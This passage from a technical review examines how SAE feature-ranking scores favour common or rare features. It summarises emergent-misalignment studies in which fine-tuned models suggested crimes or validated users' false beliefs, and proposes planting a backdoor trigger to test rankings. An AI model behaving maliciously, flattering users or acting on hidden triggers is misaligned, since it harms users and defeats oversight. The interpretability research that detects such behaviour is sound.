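One result suggests that some scores favour rare features too much. Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features by several rules and ablated each set on new prompts. Sets with the highest attribution had larger average effects than sets with the largest probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. In Gemma 2 9B, the average effect was 2.165 standardised units for the attribution sets and 0.028 for the coefficient sets. The coefficient sets also changed the activations least,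 which is consistent with their features rarely firing on new prompts. A feature can have a large coefficient and almost never be active, because a regression coefficient measures the change per unit of activation. But the comparison favours attribution, because the attribution sets were chosen for their average effect on similar prompts, and an average gives more weight to features that fire often.

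The study does not settle whether the densest or rarest features rank too high, because Guo and colleagues filtered features by firing rate before ranking them. They kept only features whose firing rate on the selection prompts fell within a chosen range, which left 648 of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B and between 1% and 3% of the dictionary for the other models. They measured how often features fired on the task prompts and, separately, at the final token, but not in general text. A feature that never fires at the end of these prompts may be very common elsewhere.

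### Circuits from regression over many prompts

Regression can also build a whole circuit. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, predict each feature's activation from the features in an earlier layer, using data from many prompts. Their method, CircuitLasso, minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|Y - A^{\top}X\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |A_{ij}|$$

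where $X$ contains the earlier activations, $Y$ the later ones and $A$ the strengths of the links. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes weak links to exactly zero. The method needs no gradients or interventions, so it is cheap to run on large dictionaries.

The penalty sets a higher threshold for rare features. Suppose an earlier feature fires in $n$ prompts, with an activation of 1, and raises a later feature by $b$ each time. If it does not overlap with other features, its link survives only when $b$ is greater than $\lambda/n$. A feature that fires in 10 prompts therefore needs an effect 100 times as large as one that fires in 1,000.

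Yin and colleagues standardise the features, which reduces this gap but doesn't close it. Before fitting, they rescale each predictor so that its squared activations sum to 1, and they convert the coefficients back afterwards. For the on/off feature, this means dividing by $\sqrt{n}$, so the smallest surviving effect becomes $\lambda/\sqrt{n}$. In the table, the penalty in each case is set so that the common feature needs an effect of 0.01 to survive.

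| Prompts in which the feature fires | Smallest surviving effect, not standardised | Smallest surviving effect, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The rare feature still needs ten times the effect. This is reasonable for summarising a dataset, because ten examples are weaker evidence than a thousand and the link improves fewer predictions. Yin and colleagues describe the result as a conservative map of the strongest dependencies, but a link's strength here depends partly on how often it is used.

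Features that survive the penalty can face the opposite bias in the final ranking. Yin and colleagues average each feature's activation over the tokens of a sentence. Suppose two features each have an activation of 10 when they fire and each raise the prediction by 0.5, but one fires on all 20 tokens and the other on only one. Their sentence averages are 10 and 0.5, so their coefficients are 0.05 and 1. For circuits that describe a whole dataset, Yin and colleagues rank features by coefficient, which gives the single-token feature a score 20 times as large. For individual prompts, they multiply the coefficient by the average activation, so the two features tie at 0.5.

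In a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the best intervention-based method tested. It averaged 3.16 errors per circuit, compared with 2.98 for the other method, and took 16 seconds instead of 49. Missing links made up 81% of its errors, compared with 75% for the other method. A penalty that removes weakly supported links would produce this pattern. However, the benchmark tests the model's own components instead of SAE features.

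Yin and colleagues also traced circuits of SAE features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Some links made sense, such as one from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for eating. Another connected hunger and thirst to words ending in "-self". They attribute this link to the two appearing in the same sentences, and observation alone cannot distinguish that kind of relationship from a causal one. When they ablated the nodes outside the circuits, the circuits were about as faithful as those from an intervention-based method. They judged the circuits by structure, running time and faithfulness over the whole dataset, not by density, so it is unclear from the results how many real links from rare features the penalty removed.

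## Contrastive comparisons between models, completions and datasets

A contrastive comparison removes only the activation that is the same on both sides, so a feature that is equally active on both gets a difference of zero, however often it fires. Common features can still produce large differences, because they have more activation that can change. Researchers at Anthropic describe many of the SAE features in a transcript as "boring", since they track syntax or particular tokens. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, they used contrastive prompts to isolate the relevant features.

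### Small shifts in common features

The simplest contrastive score is the difference in average activation. For a feature with density $p$ and an average activation of $a$ when active, the score is

$$\Delta = p'a' - pa$$

where the primes mark the second side of the comparison. Suppose a common feature fires on 40% of tokens, and further training raises its activation from 10 to 10.5. Its average goes from 4 to 4.2, a score of 0.2. A rare feature with an activation of 20 goes from firing on one token in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Its average goes from 0.002 to 0.02, a score of 0.018. The rare feature fires ten times as often as before, but it scores less than a tenth as much as a common feature that got 5% stronger. A feature with an activation of 20 that had never fired before would have to fire on one token in 100 to draw level.

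*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) chooses features for a topic using this kind of difference between text on the topic and general text. According to the paper, the score favours features that are selectively active on the topic over broadly active ones. This is true when the broadly active features are equally active in both sets of text, but a broadly active feature that is slightly more active on the topic can still rank first.

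Chance differences are also larger for common features. For an on/off feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens with activation $a$, the standard error of the difference between two samples of $N$ independent tokens is $a\sqrt{2p(1-p)/N}$. With 10,000 tokens on each side, this is about 0.07 for a feature that fires on 40% of tokens with an activation of 10. If a dictionary had a hundred such features and none had changed, about 40 would still exceed the rare feature's true score of 0.018 by chance. Running two models on the same text avoids most of this noise, because both sides then contain the same words.

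Some researchers therefore filter features by density before making comparisons. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looks for features that distinguish entities known to a model from unknown ones in four categories (players, songs, cities and films). It first excludes any feature that fires on more than 2% of random tokens, then ranks the rest by how well they separate the two groups in the category where they do worst.

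### A model before and after harmful fine-tuning

OpenAI used activation differences to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts to behave maliciously in unrelated ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on small datasets of incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

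They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. The SAE keeps 64 features active per token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 33,000. They ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, averaged each feature's activation over all tokens except the system message, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. To rank the features consistently, they averaged the increases over nine misaligned models. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that increased most, first at a fixed strength and then at a strength adjusted to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

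The ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly included several for sarcasm and one for toxic speech by morally questionable characters, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona. Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. The activation rose substantially even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which the misalignment test detected nothing.

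The ten features that mattered most ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activation, so a shortlist of 100 would have kept four of them. Activation change was a useful first filter, but none of the nine features with the largest increases were among these ten. The procedure also never steered with the other 2.1 million features, so it could have missed a feature with a small average increase but a strong effect.

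Averaging over tokens may have influenced the kind of features found. Many of the ten respond to the character of a long passage rather than to particular words. Broad misbehaviour may depend on broad features, but averaging over tokens would favour them even if it didn't.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so they expected the misaligned features to be among the most prominent changes. They also ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features still ranked in the top 100.

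The feature at the bottom of the same ranking is common but relevant. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), this feature, whose activation fell the most, is strongest on the last token of the marker that opens every assistant message and slightly active on many of the tokens that follow, so it must be common in chat text. A filter that removed features common in chats would have removed it, even though steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, a better result than with any other feature.

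*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicates these results in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a different score. It subtracts the original model's average activation vector at the last token before the answer from the fine-tuned model's, then ranks features by how closely their directions match this difference. The number of tokens on which a feature fires no longer affects its rank, but the number of prompts still does, because a concept that appears on one prompt in 50 contributes only a fiftieth of its strength to the average. From the top 200 of 131,072 features, the study picked ten per model by hand, with help from automatic labels and steering results. Setting those ten to zero at a single layer substantially reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

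The replication also included a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, in which the same features rose by a surprising amount. Part of the shift therefore came from fine-tuning in general, and comparing only with the original model would have misattributed it to misalignment. Later work still starts from activation differences because testing every feature would take too much computation. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), for example, uses them to select candidate features from SAEs with more than 60,000 features before testing which ones affect misalignment.

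### Attribution on paired completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the features that change most in the earlier OpenAI procedure are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. Their December 2025 follow-up uses one model instead of two and compares attributions instead of activations. They sample the model several times on the same prompt, then pair a completion that shows the bad behaviour with one that does not.

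For each completion, they estimate how much each feature made it more likely. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation vector over a large range of prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. The output measure is the completion's log-loss, which is lower when the model finds the completion more likely, and $g_t$ is its gradient with respect to $a_t$. The attribution is

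$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

This is the usual attribution formula with the average as the baseline. Because the output measure is a loss, the minus sign makes the score positive when the feature helped produce the completion.

The score is the attribution for the bad completion $C$ minus the attribution for the good completion $C'$. Both follow the same prompt, and the model reads from left to right, so the activations on the prompt are identical. Only the gradients differ, and the score simplifies to

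$$\delta_{i,t}(C)-\delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t-g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

where $g'_t$ is the gradient for the good completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this over the tokens of the prompt and over all pairs. Three invented features illustrate what the pairing cancels.

| Feature | Activation above average | Gradient, bad completion | Gradient, good completion | Difference in attribution |
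|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Specific to the behaviour | 1 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Broad | 8 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.48 |

The grammar feature makes both completions more likely by the same amount, so it cancels even though it has the largest attribution on each. The broad feature's gradient differs much less between the two completions than the specific feature's does, but its activation is eight times as far above average, so the broad feature ranks first. Pairing removes features that help both completions equally, but not the advantage of being strongly active or of being active on many tokens of the prompt. It also keeps any other difference between the completions, so if the bad ones tend to be more emotional, features for emotional language will score highly.

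### Results of the two case studies

In the first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions, scored a dictionary of 2 million features and kept the 100 with the largest attribution differences. Many of these features had directions close to those of words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The second case study used 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate completions and a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

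For comparison, they also took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with every feature on both lists, trying to suppress the bad behaviour in the misaligned model and to produce it in the aligned model. GPT-5 graded the answers. In both case studies, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the behaviour in either direction, and its features had a larger average effect.

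This is good evidence that the new procedure finds more features that affect behaviour. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report firing frequencies for either list, so their results don't show that the gain came from reducing frequency bias. The activation list might have contained many common features that shifted slightly, or mostly rare features that changed without affecting the behaviour. Attribution would improve on the activation list in both cases, because its gradient gives more weight to features that influence the completion.

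The two lists differ in more than the score. One comes from comparing two models, and the other from comparing completions from a single model. The attribution score measures the activation vector's projection on each feature's direction, while the earlier procedure used the SAE's sparse activations. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement.

The steering test may also favour attribution, because steering measures what a feature can do and the gradient estimates much the same thing for small changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish features that could cause a completion, which a gradient alone can find, from those that did cause it, which must also have been active. Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model comes closer to testing whether it caused the completion, but subtracting a direction can push the activation below its normal level, which ablation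 would not do.

### The "provocative" feature

The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both case studies. It also produced the bad behaviour more strongly than any other feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Its direction is close to those of words like "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it fires most strongly on long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary. Steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory text.

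One explanation is that the two behaviours share a mechanism, and a model inclined to be provocative is more likely both to give harmful answers and to endorse a user's bad beliefs. The steering results support this, because the same direction increased both behaviours. Another explanation is that the bad completions in both datasets had a more dramatic tone than the good ones. The attribution score would then pick out the tone, and steering towards an extreme tone could produce answers that a grader marks as bad, even if tone did not make the original answers harmful.

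Frequency could also help explain why the provocative feature topped both lists, if it was active on most of the prompts in both case studies. Measuring the feature's density and its share of the total score on each prompt would help to separate these explanations, as would testing pairs in which the good completions were as heated as the bad ones.

### Dictionaries trained on two models

Some model comparisons use a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for each model. If one model's direction has almost no length, the feature counts as exclusive to the other model. This test doesn't directly use how often a feature fires, but Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features tend to fire more often and be more polysemantic than shared ones, which makes them hard to interpret.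 According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they fire about ten times as often as shared features.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for a limited number of features. A feature for a shared concept reduces the reconstruction error in both models, while a feature for an exclusive concept reduces it in only one model. Other things being equal, an exclusive concept would have to occur twice as often to justify its own feature, and several exclusive concepts might have to share one. An experiment with artificial data supports this explanation. A dictionary of 1,024 features for 700 known concepts reproduced the gap in density, but the gap disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 concepts.

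The pattern does not hold for every pair of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a conventional model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token. Features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were denser than the shared ones, but those exclusive to the conventional model were less dense.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the usual sparsity penalty can make a feature look specific to a chat model when the base model's activations contain it too. This was true of most of the apparently chat-only features in its test. Common features can therefore fill a list of differences because of how the dictionary was trained, even if the score has no frequency bias.

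### Differences between sets of texts

The same methods can compare two datasets by running one model on both. While building a detector for harmful requests, Smith and colleagues used SAE features to compare harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset with harmful ones from HarmBench. They inspected the features whose average activations differed most, and one of the best at separating the two sets seemed to be a feature for question marks. Only the Alpaca prompts included questions, because the harmful prompts were all instructions. A detector trained on this data could have learned to treat questions as safe.

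The question-mark feature's high rank was correct, since the two datasets did differ in their use of question marks, but that difference was a fault in the data and had nothing to do with harm. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before they trained their detectors. Better frequency correction would not have solved the problem, and might have hidden it by lowering the feature's rank. Paired prompts with the same format would have cancelled the feature, just as paired completions cancel a feature for grammar.

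*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* turns this kind of comparison into a general tool. The tool runs each document through a model with an SAE and records each feature's highest activation. To compare two datasets, it considers only whether each feature fired at all in a document. It then subtracts the share of documents in which the feature fired in one dataset from the share in the other, and keeps up to 200 features with a difference above 3 percentage points. A language model relabels these features and summarises them as at most ten hypotheses, and another language model checks each hypothesis against the documents.

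Counting the documents in which a feature fires changes which features have an advantage. If a feature with density $p$ fires independently on each token, it fires in a share $1-(1-p)^n$ of $n$-token documents. The table shows how this share changes in 200-token documents when a feature's density rises by 10%.

| Density | Change in share of tokens | Share of documents | Change in share of documents |
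|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 points | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.5% | 0.05 points | 63% | 3.5 points |
| One token in a million | 0.00001 points | 0.02% | 0.002 points |

The most common feature has by far the largest change in share of tokens, but no change in share of documents, because it already fires in every document. When features are ranked by documents, the one with a density of 0.5% comes first and is the only one above the 3-point cutoff. The document score removes the advantage of very dense features but still puts very rare ones at a disadvantage.

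A feature that fires in fewer than 3% of the target documents can never qualify for the list. In a comparison of 1,000 responses from each model, a behaviour must appear in more than 30 extra responses to be included. The tool found that Grok-4 asked for clarification and invited further conversation more often than nine other models, and both behaviours are common. It would have missed a dangerous response that one model gives five times in a thousand, because the cutoff would exclude any feature specific to that response.

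The same SAE can find rarer patterns with a different score. In another test, the study hid ten generated texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. It then looked for pairs of features that occurred together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and it recovered the hidden combinations. This worked because the score divides by expected frequency, as do the ratio, z-score and inverse-frequency scores that researchers use elsewhere. But the score still depends on the SAE having features for the concepts involved. A smaller SAE with 16,000 features failed the test, probably because it often had no feature for concepts such as Croatian.

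Taking the maximum preserves a feature that fires only once in a document. Anthropic has tested averaging instead, training an SAE on activation vectors averaged over a whole message. This produces one short list of features per message instead of one per token. In an example where an assistant wrongly answered a number puzzle, the top feature concerned incorrect answers in such puzzles, while the top features of an ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic. A language model preferred the averaged features as a full description of a message 77% of the time. However, they were worse for picking out a message from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE's features, probably in part because averaging dilutes concepts that appear on only a few tokens.

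### A test that reports density

To find out whether attribution reduces frequency bias, a researcher would need to report how many common and rare features each list contains, and how many of each kind affect the behaviour. Totals are not enough. In the invented example below, 24 of 100 features can steer the behaviour in both versions of the attribution list, compared with 18 on the activation list.

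| List | Common features that steer | Rarer features that steer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 6 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 18 of 100 |
| Attribution difference, version A | 3 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 24 of 100 |
| Attribution difference, version B | 12 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 24 of 100 |

In version A, common features succeed 10% of the time and rarer ones 30%, the same rates as on the activation list, so the whole gain comes from replacing common features with rarer ones. In version B, the mix of common and rare features is unchanged, and the gain comes from choosing better common features. Only version A would be evidence that attribution corrects a bias towards frequent features.

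Both scores should also use the same texts. Activation differences are all zero on the prompt that paired completions share, so the researcher would have to compute both scores on the completions. They should measure density in both a general reference corpus and the texts being compared, since it can differ widely between them.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* already groups features into logarithmic frequency bins, but for a different question: how well an ordinary text embedding predicts whether each feature fires. It drops features that fire in fewer than ten of about 2,000 test documents, so a test of very rare features would need a much larger sample.

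The clearest test would use a planted difference. A researcher could train a model to misbehave only after a trigger phrase, identify the feature that responds to the phrase, and confirm by ablation that it causes the misbehaviour. The researcher would then put the phrase in half of the test prompts, then one in 20, then one in 200, and record the feature's rank each time. The feature's effect per firing would stay the same, so a steady fall in rank would show how much the score depends on frequency.

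## Corrections compared: density cutoffs, normalisation and training penalties

The simplest way to stop common features from filling a shortlist is to hide them. A researcher can also keep them and change the score, or train a dictionary that contains fewer of them. Each method can make a ranking easier to read but can also remove information that the model uses.

### Density cutoffs

A density cutoff hides every feature that fires on more than a chosen share of tokens. It takes little compute, because it needs only one number per feature, and it affects very little of the dictionary. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B and found that fewer than 80 features (under 0.06%) fired on more than 10% of tokens. Such features make up a much larger share of a list of active features than of the dictionary. If 75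 of them each fired on 20% of tokens, an average of 15 would be active per token.

The usual cutoff of 10% is a convention, and several useful features have densities close to it. Sun and colleagues counted how many features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B have densities above 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. These counts, together with the densities they give for particular features, suggest what each cutoff would hide.

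| Cutoff | What it would hide | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Everything in the rows below, plus a group of part-of-speech features in the first five layers | Narrow features, such as the one for tokens beginning with "Br" (0.6%) |
| 10% | Alphabet features for R, T, M, D, C, I and U (11% to 16%), and part-of-speech features just above 10% | Part-of-speech features between 5% and 10% |
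| 20% | At least one member of every context-binding pair in the main steering results | The alphabet features above |
| 30% | Mostly members of opposite pairs | Any context-binding features between 20% and 30% |

Lowering the density cutoff from 20% to 10% would hide the general alphabet feature for R but keep the narrower one for "Br", even though the two have similar functions. This would matter to someone studying how the model chooses its next token, but probably not to someone tracing how it recalled a fact.

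Features with a density above 20% also seem more consistent across the model. Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces that dense features span in different layers. The first five layers shared one subspace, layers 10 to 22 shared another, and the last few layers differed from both. The pattern was clearer for features above 20% than for those above 10%. This suggests that the model carries some of the same information through many layers, which is a reason to study the densest features as well as hide them.

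A cutoff can also split a pair of features that represent opposite ends of one quantity. If one fires on 22% of tokens and the other on 18%, a 20% cutoff removes the first and keeps the second, so the quantity would appear in the list on some prompts and be missing on others. Applying the cutoff to the pair's combined density would avoid this.

The effect of a density cutoff also depends on the corpus used to measure density. A feature for brackets might fire on 3% of tokens in news articles and 15% in computer code, so a 10% cutoff would keep it when measured on news but hide it when measured on code. A filter is easier to interpret if the researcher reports the corpus along with the cutoff.

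### Filters in attribution graphs

The main public tools for attribution graphs filter by influence. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps nodes up to 80% of cumulative influence and links up to 98% by default, and allows at most 7,500 feature nodes. None of its documented command-line options involves density. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) announced that the library was available on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, and mentioned adjustable pruning settings but no density cutoff.

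Researchers can still apply a density cutoff by hand. The library can save a raw graph to a file for further processing, and Neuronpedia publishes densities for the Gemma Scope features. Sun and colleagues got their densities from Neuronpedia.

The result of a density cutoff depends on whether it is applied before or after influence is calculated. Suppose a dense feature has 40% of the influence on the output, and a rare feature supplies half of the dense feature's input. The rare feature then has 20% of the influence through this path. If the researcher deletes the dense feature before calculating influence, the rare feature loses that 20%, even though its effect in the model hasn't changed.

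Hiding dense features after pruning causes a different problem. In the earlier example, pruning kept only ten common features, so hiding them would leave an empty graph. It is better to calculate influence on the full graph, set the dense features aside, recalculate each remaining node's share, and then prune.

### Normalised scores

Normalisation keeps every feature in the ranking but adjusts the score for how often the feature fires. In a contrastive comparison with $n$ texts on each side, let $x$ be the share of target texts in which a feature fires, $y$ the share of comparison texts, and $q$ the average of the two. Four possible scores are

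$$\text{difference} = x-y \qquad\qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{x}{y}$$

$$z = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2q(1-q)/n}} \qquad\qquad \text{weighted difference} = (x-y)\,w(q)$$

The z-score divides the difference by the variation expected from chance. The last score uses inverse-frequency weighting, in which the weight $w(q)$ falls as the feature becomes more common. One option is $w = \ln(1/q)$, which resembles a weight that search engines use to favour rare words. Another is $w = 1/q$, which favours rare features more strongly.

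The table compares a common feature with a rare one, using 10,000 texts on each side.

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target texts | 44% | 1% |
| Share of comparison texts | 40% | 0.01% |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.0099 |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 100 |
| z-score | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| Difference × ln(1/q) | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| Difference × 1/q | 0.095 | 1.96 |

The difference score is four times as high for the common feature as for the rare one. The other scores all rank the rare feature first, by a factor that ranges from 1.5 with the logarithmic weight to about 90 with the ratio. Each formula builds in a different assumption about how much a rare feature should count, so none is a neutral correction.

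At the same rates, but with only 100 texts on each side, the common feature would be expected to fire in about 44 target texts and 40 comparison texts, and the rare one in one target text and 0.01 comparison texts. There is a 37% chance that the rare feature would not fire in any target text, and a 99% chance that it would not fire in any comparison text. If it fired in no comparison texts, calculating its ratio would mean dividing by zero. At the expected rates, the z-scores fall to 0.6 for the common feature and 1.0 for the rare one, so neither difference can be distinguished from chance.

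Adding 1 to every count avoids dividing by zero. If the rare feature fires once in the target texts and never in the comparison texts, its adjusted ratio is 2, compared with 50.5 in the larger sample. That still ranks it above the common feature, whose ratio is 1.1, because of a single text.

In a large dictionary, many features would get high ratios this way by luck. Suppose 10,000 features each fire in 0.1% of texts on both sides. With 100 texts a side, about 860 would fire at least once in the target texts and never in the comparison texts. Each would have an infinite ratio, and the $1/q$ weight would give each the maximum score of 2. Random rare features would then fill the list in place of the common ones.

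The z-score guards against this. If a feature fires in $a$ target texts and $b$ comparison texts, and both numbers are small compared with $n$, its z-score is approximately

$$z \approx \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

A feature that fires once in the target texts and never in the comparison texts has a z-score of 1, and one that fires nine times in the target texts and never in the comparison texts has a z-score of 3. Some frequency bias remains. A feature that fires in 100 target texts and 10 comparison texts scores 8.6, while one that fires in 10 and 1 scores 2.7, even though both are ten times as common in the target texts. When a feature becomes ten times rarer in both sets, its difference in counts falls by a factor of ten and its z-score by a factor of about three, while its ratio stays the same.

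Very large samples bring common features back to the top of a z-score ranking. With a million texts on each side, a feature that rises from 40% to 40.5% of texts scores 7.2. The change is real, but the score does not measure whether it is large enough to matter.

Testing many features also produces false positives. In a dictionary of 131,000 features where nothing had changed, roughly 180 would have z-scores above 3 by chance, assuming they all fired often enough for the normal approximation to hold. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a statistical method called model-X knockoffs to select SAE features while controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that are false findings.

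A reasonable compromise is to use one score to decide which features have enough evidence and another to rank them. For example, a researcher could require at least 20 firings and a z-score above 5, then sort the remaining features by ratio. The rare feature in the example would pass with 10,000 texts. With 100 it would fail, but only because the sample was too small, so the failure wouldn't be evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

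### Effect per firing and matched frequencies

All the scores above measure changes in firing, not effects on the output. Dividing an average attribution by the feature's density corrects for frequency directly and gives the average effect per firing. For the invented features in the theory section, this recovers the effects of 0.01 for D and 2 for R.

However, R fires only about once in 10,000 tokens, so in a sample of that size one unusual sentence could determine its score. Publishing the effect per firing and the number of firings alongside the average effect would let readers see whether a low rank came from a weak effect or from rare firing, and how many examples support the estimate. The two added figures take almost no extra computation.

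Frequency can also distort comparisons between whole dictionaries, because larger dictionaries tend to have rarer features. When Tian and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, they reweighted features so that differences in firing frequency could not explain the result. Larger dictionaries still had lower average sensitivity, and among dictionaries of the same size, those with more active features per token still had higher sensitivity. Reweighting works only at frequencies where all the compared dictionaries have features, and it cannot restore very rare features that an earlier filter removed.

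### Why sparsity penalties permit dense features

Instead of correcting a ranking, researchers can try to prevent dense features from forming. Much depends on what the training penalty charges for. A JumpReLU SAE, the design that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Its sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active features. Averaged over a batch of tokens, the penalty is

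$$\lambda \sum_i \hat p_i$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of tokens in the batch on which feature $i$ fires. Only the sum matters. Four features that each fire on 10% of tokens cost 0.4λ, and so do one feature at 37% and three at 1%. This is why an L0 penalty ignores the spread of frequencies. If a dense feature reduces the reconstruction error enough, training will keep it. Smith and colleagues point out that much the same applies to TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features directly.

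Unlike an L0 penalty, the penalty in Gated SAEs depends on the size of the activations. A feature that fires on 40% of tokens with an average activation of 10 receives ten times the penalty of one that fires equally often with an average activation of 1, while an L0 penalty would be the same for both. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tended to have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs. In *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, an online discussion of the work, one of the researchers guessed that a penalty on activation size would remove the dense features from JumpReLU SAEs too. They had not checked this, and such a penalty made reconstruction worse at a given level of sparsity.

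Having fewer dense features does not necessarily make a dictionary better. Features drawn at random from the three types of SAE were about equally easy to interpret in both human and automated tests. The dense JumpReLU features were harder to interpret than the others, but they were easier to interpret in sparser dictionaries. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gated SAEs may just split dense features into several less frequent ones.

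### The quadratic-frequency penalty

Smith and colleagues changed the JumpReLU penalty so that it does depend on how firings are spread across features:

$$\lambda \sum_i \hat p_i\left(1+\frac{\hat p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The constant $p_0$ is a frequency scale. The penalty on a feature that fires much less often than $p_0$ is about the same as before, while the penalty on one that fires much more often grows with the square of its frequency. The table gives the penalty on one feature in units of $\lambda$.

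| Density | L0 penalty | Quadratic, $p_0$ = 0.1 | Quadratic, $p_0$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0001001 | 0.000101 |

They also considered a simpler penalty, proportional to $\hat p_i^2$ alone. For a fixed average frequency, minimising this penalty means minimising the variance of the frequencies. This pushes features towards the average, so the dictionary ends up without very common or very rare features, which would be a problem for anyone looking for rare ones. The extra 1 in the formula avoids this by penalising every feature at no less than the ordinary rate.

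During training, the penalty acts on a feature only through its threshold. In an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, the threshold settles where the least useful firings reduce the reconstruction error by about $\lambda$. Under the quadratic penalty, each extra firing raises the penalty by $\lambda(1+2p/p_0)$, which is $9\lambda$ for a feature with a density $p$ of 40% and a scale $p_0$ of 0.1. The threshold therefore rises, and the feature stops firing where it contributed least. Other features may then take over some of what it represented, and the rest becomes reconstruction error.

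Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model. They trained dictionaries of 131,000 features from scratch on instruction data, using frequency scales of 0.1 and 0.01, and compared them with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK dictionaries. The penalty largely eliminated features with frequencies above 10%. The rest of the frequency distribution kept its shape, particularly with a scale of 0.1. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with Gated and TopK dictionaries.

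The effect on interpretability was less clear. When Smith and colleagues weighted each feature's score by its frequency, the new dictionaries tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. The new dictionaries also became more interpretable as L0 rose beyond a certain point, while other types became less interpretable. The researchers had no good explanation for this and did not investigate it further.

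Penalties that depend on batches may also neglect rare features, because these rarely appear in a batch. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a feature that fires on one token in a million appears in about one batch in 244. Jin and colleagues worried about this with their own penalty, which aims to reduce splitting and absorption and acts more strongly on features that are frequent in the batch. They found no sign of the problem in their test on the 26 letters. The issue is minor for the quadratic penalty because it does not target rare features.

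### Does the penalty hide the problem?

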